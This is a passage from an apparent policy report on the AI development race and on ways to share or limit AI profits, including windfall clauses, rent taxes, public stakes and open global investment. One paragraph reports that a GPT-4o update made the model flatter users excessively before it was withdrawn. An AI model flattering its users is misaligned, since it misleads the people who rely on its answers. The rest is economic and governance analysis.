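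OpenAI faced a similar complaint about GPT-4o in 2024. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into a week to meet a launch date, and that the company had planned a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

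The Financial Times reported a broader change the following year. Some testers had only days to examine new models, down from months, according to *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and was confident in its methods. Both explanations could be true, so the shorter time alone doesn't show that the tests got worse.

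OpenAI did admit a mistake in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days. A wish to please customers seems to explain the launch better than a race with a particular rival does.

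In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and make AI's dangers worse. Neither his warning nor these cases show how often companies hurry. Journalists hear about a rushed launch when an employee is unhappy enough to talk, and they rarely write about launches that go to plan. Suppose developers released 50 models and reporters uncovered three rushed launches. The share of launches that were rushed would be 6% if every rushed launch became public, but 30% if only one in five did.

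Even a complete list wouldn't show what the company would have done without competition. A better test would check whether a developer gave less time and fewer staff to testing its models, including those it never released, when a rival was about to launch. Companies have records of this, and a board member or regulator can ask for them.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

OpenAI's proposal requires rivals to cooperate, which American antitrust law can make risky. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the reasons, such as agreements to fix prices or to cut output to keep prices up. They judge many others, including most joint research, by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to pause development might look like a cut in output, because customers would have to wait longer for a better or cheaper model.

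Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an investigation can be enough to deter developers from cooperating, even when the law would allow it. He lists several ways they could work together, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, and pausing if a model crosses an agreed danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information. A pause is legally harder because it directly affects what the companies sell.

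Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 to explain what safety coordination antitrust law permits. The government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors dated from 2000, and regulators withdrew them later in 2024. Felstead suggests that regulators issue new guidance, or that Congress protect safety work as it already protects some joint research and information sharing. Under one existing law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project pay only actual damages, instead of three times that amount, if they lose an antitrust case.

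Guidance would give less protection than a new law, because even if the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to sue, state governments and customers can still bring antitrust cases. But a broad exemption from antitrust law could do harm, because developers that met to discuss launch dates for safety reasons could use the same meetings to avoid competing on price. Congress could limit this risk by protecting exchanges of information about tests and accidents but not about prices or customers. If developers agreed to pause, they could report their progress to an outside evaluator, who would tell the others only whether everyone was keeping to the agreement.

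Developers would avoid most of the antitrust problem if a law set the pace, as Amodei wants, because they would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a developer from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. A company that blames antitrust for its speed should be able to say what agreement it would sign if the law allowed.

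## Choose a way to limit or share the returns

People who want to limit or share AI's profits may aim to spread the money more widely, or to weaken the incentive to race by narrowing the gap between what first and second place earn. Advocates often promise that a proposal will do both, but most proposals only spread the money.

Suppose the winner of a race earns $100 billion a year and the runner-up earns $20 billion. A 50% tax on both raises $60 billion for the public, but winning still pays five times as much as losing. The tax also halves the income that each company would lose in a catastrophe, so a developer that weighs profit against the risk of catastrophe will choose much as it did before. Managers who fear for their own lives might slow down a little, because the tax reduces the value of winning but not their fear of a catastrophe. If the winner instead had to pay the runner-up $40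 billion, both would end up with $60 billion and neither would gain by rushing, but the public would get nothing.

For any proposal, an analyst should ask who must agree to it, when it takes effect, whether it narrows this gap, and how a developer could avoid it.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed thresholds that rise with the world economy, so that inflation and ordinary growth don't trigger the promise. The rates work like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume that the world produces about $120 trillion a year.

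| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| More than 10% | More than $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates as an illustration. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second band, and they found no company in history that would have reached the third.

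In Peterson's main case, Anthropic must produce about $367 billion of cash in year ten, or about 0.3% of world output, to justify its May 2026 valuation. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $247 billion. That comes to about $2.5 billion, which is less than 0.7% of that year's cash, or roughly 30 cents for each person in the world.

The clause applies to profit before tax, while the $367 billion is what remains after tax and investment. If the profit before tax were $500 billion, Anthropic would owe $3.8 billion. But world output will also have grown by then, which will raise the first threshold. If output grows by 5% a year in dollar terms, the threshold will be about $195 billion, and the payment on $367 billion will fall to $1.7 billion.

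Under the clause, a developer could earn enough to justify a valuation near a trillion dollars and still give away a smaller share of its profit than the roughly 1% that large American companies typically donate. The clause requires a large share only at much higher profits. A company that earned 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion, roughly 10% of its profit. A board that wants to share the profits investors already expect would need to set much lower thresholds.

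### The legal case and the ways around it

Directors of American companies must act in their company's interests, but courts let them make reasonable donations. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, judges have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. Payments due under a windfall clause could exceed that limit.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and adjusted for the 99% chance that the company never pays, the promise costs about $650 million today. They compare this to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time even though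 he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The argument should be easier to make for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are public benefit corporations.

The expected cost of the promise rises as a windfall becomes more likely, so O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early. At their rates and on Peterson's path, all of Anthropic's future payments would still be worth only about $6 billion today, less than 1% of its May valuation. A clause that gave away 20% of all profit would cost shareholders roughly 20% of the company's value, and directors would find that much harder to defend as a donation.

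A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, but the clause can count the profits of the whole group. It might also sell its best model to a company that hasn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit too. The most difficult case is a developer that spends everything it earns on its next model. Research spending reduces reported profit, so that developer would owe nothing for as long as the race continued.

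The clause also has to define profit carefully. A noncash accounting charge, like the one behind most of Anthropic's 2026 losses, could eliminate a payment in an otherwise very profitable year.

Even a well-written contract might fail against a company that earns more than 1% of world output, because it could afford to fight in court for years or put pressure on officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the organisation that distributes the money should have an ownership stake, have its legal costs covered, and have access to any AI that would help the company in court. They accept that a contract can't guarantee that the rule of law will survive such a concentration of wealth.

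### When a windfall clause slows the race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In the version where everyone's capabilities are public, the leader chooses this level of safety:

```
s = lead / (λ × e)        (or s = 1, if this comes to more than 1)

λ = (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)
```

As before, e is the gap between winning and losing. τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. d measures how much less a company values a donated dollar than one it keeps, so a d of 0.4 means it values the donated dollar at 60 cents.

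In the earlier example with e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. The table shows how a pledge would change the chance that the winner's AI is safe.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of safety if companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents | Chance of safety if they consider it worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7%, as for Anthropic above | 30% | 30% |
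| 10% | 32% | 30% |
| 50% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 30% |

If companies don't care about the donations, the pledge, like the flat tax, makes winning less valuable but also leaves the winner with less to lose in a disaster. If they do care, losing becomes more bearable because the loser benefits from the donations as much as the winner does.

A large pledge can even make the leader better off. Without one, the leader has a 30% chance of enjoying the whole prize. With an 80% pledge, it is certain to succeed, keeps 20% of the prize and values the donated part as much as keeping another 48%, for a total of 68%. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain more from joining when the race is more dangerous. They also find that companies would rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead, although the leader would like a weaker clause.

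These results hold only if every serious competitor joins, so Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only when all of them have signed. A single developer that stayed out, perhaps in another country, could keep the clause from taking effect. The companies must also value the causes that receive the money, and nobody has measured whether they do. Tan's proposal to share the prize with the losing rival doesn't require companies to value those causes.

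### Taxes on AI's gains

A government can tax a developer without the developer's consent, and change the rate as it learns how profitable AI is. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider which taxes would work as AI replaces human labour. Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so their revenue could fall just as more people need help.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption for as long as people do most of it. This could include a tax on tokens sold to consumers but not to businesses. They would mostly avoid taxing the computing equipment that businesses use, because this would discourage useful investment. A token tax spreads some of AI's gains, but customers may pay much of it through higher prices, so it isn't a reliable way to tax a developer's profit.

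A tax on rents would reach it more directly. A rent, such as a monopoly profit, is any return above the minimum investors would have accepted to make the investment. If they would have funded a model for a 15% return and they earn 40%, the government could in theory take the extra 25 percentage points without stopping the project.

The usual objection to such a tax, or to any cap on profits, is that it deters investment, because an extraordinary profit may be the reward for a large risk. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a one in four chance of bringing in $480 billion, but otherwise brings in nothing. On average it brings in $120 billion, so it is worth doing. If the government takes half the profit from a success, investors keep $290 billion when the project succeeds, or $72.5 billion on average. That is less than the project costs, so they will refuse to invest.

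The government can solve this by sharing the losses as well. If it also refunds half the $100 billion after a failure, the average rises to $110 billion and the project goes ahead. Korinek and Lockwood note that treating gains and losses equally is difficult in practice. Voters might object to paying $50 billion to the investors of a failed AI company. A very high cap deters investors less because they seldom expect to reach it, but OpenAI still abandoned its cap when it needed far more money.

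A tax weakens the race only if it takes a larger share from the winner than from the runner-up. In Gan's model, halving the prize's share of the industry's value cut the chance of catastrophe by about a third, but a tax on the prize alone would have to take two thirds of it to have the same effect. Like a windfall clause, a tax on profit also lets a developer owe less by spending more on research, which could speed up the race.

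Korinek and Lockwood also consider a much more distant economy in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, so taxes on wages and human consumption raise little. They compare taxing this capital to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4%. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best tax rises to about 11%.

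National taxes mainly help the country that collects them. A country that buys AI but hosts no developer could tax its own customers but would struggle to tax the developer's profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give this as one reason to also want a windfall clause, whose payments could go anywhere.

### Universal basic capital and the Windfall Trust

Universal basic capital would give everyone an investment that grows with the economy, instead of a regular payment from taxes. In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels argue that it spreads ownership before the profits arrive and could appeal to both left and right. They point to Australia's compulsory retirement savings, which have grown since 1992 to about $4.2 trillion, more than the country's annual output.

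Schemes that depend on people's own savings do little for those who have none. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 saved. The new Trump Accounts give eligible American children $1,000 invested in large companies, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a 7% return, the $1,000 alone would grow to about $3,400 by age 18, while an account to which the family added the maximum every year would hold about $173,000. A government that wants to spread AI's gains this way has to put in much more of the money itself.

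One possible source is a "data dividend", a tax on companies that profit from the public's data. A study for the Berggruen Institute estimated that a 1% tax on revenue from this data in California would have raised $434 million in 2021, about $11 per resident. Berggruen and Gardels think it would raise much more now.

Accounts that hold an ordinary stock market fund also exclude developers that are still private, and only part of the fund's money goes into AI. The accounts make people somewhat less dependent on wages, but they don't change the gap between first and second place, because the developers earn the same profits as before.

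The Windfall Trust is trying to extend the idea to the whole world. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, began researching it as a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share, perhaps with money from windfall clauses. To pay everyone $100 a year from a 4% return, the fund would need about $20 trillion.

The Windfall Trust's published work so far is mostly research and discussion. At a workshop in Washington in 2026, it asked more than 40 specialists to consider a scenario for 2030 in which economic growth had nearly doubled but underemployment had risen from 8% to 14%. They expected unrest to grow and retraining to fall short. The trust also planned a workshop with the Bank of Korea for July, and reported that South Korea's prime minister had proposed linking a basic income to a tax on AI wealth. The trust's co-founder Anna Yelizarova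 has proposed a "global dividend" to share AI's gains across borders, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025).

### Foundations and founders as owners

A charity can share in a developer's success before any windfall arrives. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held a stake in the company worth about $130 billion, and it pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks.

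The foundation has to sell shares to keep this promise, because OpenAI is unlikely to pay big dividends while it runs a deficit. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the foundation could raise $25 billion by selling about 3% of the company. It would give up the future profits on those shares but keep its control of the board. If the share price fell by half, the foundation would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

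Anthropic's founders have made a larger promise. Their shares were worth about $163 billion at the first-day price, and the 80% they have pledged to give away came to about $130 billion. Anthropic itself has pledged $350 million for economic research and retraining, which is less than two days of revenue at its October run rate.

Such pledges depend on a few people, who choose the causes and may also choose the timing. The pledges don't reduce the profit from winning. They could give a charity a reason to want the developer to win, since the charity's shares would then pay for more good work. An analyst should ask whether a pledge is legally binding, whether it has a deadline, and whether it is for a sum of money or a share of the company.

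### Public ownership

Several American politicians want the government to own part of the AI industry. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of AI companies, and Altman told him privately that he supported public ownership but not at that level (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). President Trump spoke of "a partnership with the American public". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed fund that OpenAI would donate shares to, and reported that Anthropic was not taking part.

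Cameron (2026), in a blog post opposing the idea, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, says Sanders's fund would hold about $7 trillion. That is roughly $20,000 for each American, and a 4% payout would give each person about $800 a year. But half of OpenAI and Anthropic was worth only about $1.3 trillion at the March valuation and the first-day price. The rest of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies or much higher share prices. The government might also have to pay for the shares. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that American courts could treat a forced transfer as a taking of property that requires compensation. If the government paid the full price, the public would gain only if AI did better than investors expected.

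Korinek and Lockwood see public stakes partly as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little but people keep their jobs, and if it replaces workers, the shares should pay more while wage tax revenue falls. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may also hope public stakes will protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

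Ownership could also make the public want faster AI development. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* presents the public's interest in AI's success as an advantage, because part-owners have a reason to support and shape AI. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that the government would have an incentive to keep the companies from ever failing. A regulator that owned half of a developer would lose money whenever it delayed a dangerous model.

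The payment gives people only a weak reason to hurry. If a year's delay cost each American $800 but lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, nearly everyone should want the delay. But people would notice a missing payment more easily than a slightly smaller risk, so politicians might still favour speed. The government could reduce the conflict of interest by separating the fund from the regulator and giving the fund non-voting shares.

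Shares without votes would also prevent the fund from slowing the race. A fund with equal stakes in every developer would care little which one won, and with enough votes it could press all of them to slow down. But it could just as easily press them to raise prices, so antitrust authorities would have reason to object. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Slower development may or may not be one of those benefits, depending on who casts the fund's votes.

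### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants people and governments everywhere to be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he describes companies that operate under their home government's safety rules and have strong protection against seizure. Some shares, which anyone could buy, might carry one vote, and others might carry ten or a thousand. Foreign countries could also invest, each up to a limit of perhaps 20%. The companies might place data centres in several countries so that no single government could easily seize everything.

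Bostrom argues that this is more realistic than a new international body, because it relies on existing property law and is already close to how the industry works. He also thinks it would be less unequal than an American state project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

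Both figures are extremely unequal, and people without savings could not buy shares unless a government or charity bought them on their behalf. Those who can buy shares pay a price that already reflects the profits other investors expect. They may also get as little control as Anthropic's public shareholders have.

Bostrom suggests that foreign owners might be less willing to race, because they would share the profits if an American company won. The effect may be small at the ownership stakes he has in mind. In Tan's example, the follower needed about 44% of the value before the race ended, more than twice the 20% limit. Bostrom also considers a version with a single AGI company, which would have no domestic rivals to race against but would be a monopoly.

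His model conflicts with some of the other proposals because the host government would reassure foreign investors by promising not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes on it. This promise would make it difficult for the country to adopt Sanders's plan or a very high tax on AI profits later.

### Match the instrument to the aim

The last row of this table is the payment from winner to runner-up.

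| Instrument | Who must agree | When it takes effect | Does it weaken the race? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The developer, and all its rivals if the aim is to slow the race | Above a very high profit | Only with a large pledge to causes that rivals value | Reinvest the profit, or fight the contract |
| Tax on exceptional profits | A legislature | When the law says | Only if the winner pays a much larger share | Move profits abroad, or spend more on research |
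| Universal basic capital | A legislature, if public money pays for it | When the accounts open, though gains take years | No | Avoid whatever tax pays for the accounts |
| Foundation stake or personal pledge | The owners | When they sell shares or receive dividends | No | Delay the gifts, or issue shares that dilute the stake |
| Public stake | A legislature, or owners who donate shares | When the government gets the shares | Only if the fund owns all the main rivals and can use its votes | Issue new shares, or keep control in a special class |
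| Open global investment | The company and its home government | When foreigners buy shares | Slightly, if rivals own large stakes | Sell shares with few votes |
| Payment to the runner-up | The rivals, and probably antitrust authorities | When one of them wins | Yes, if it is large enough | Hide profits, or dispute who came second |

A government that wants to spread the gains can start with taxes or a public fund, neither of which requires the developers' consent. There are fewer ways to slow the race. The most direct is the payment to the runner-up, but it would send billions to another AI company instead of the public, and a company that expected to be paid for losing might do less useful work, including on safety. A contract could require each company to meet a safety standard to qualify for the payment, but the companies would then need an outside judge they all trusted.
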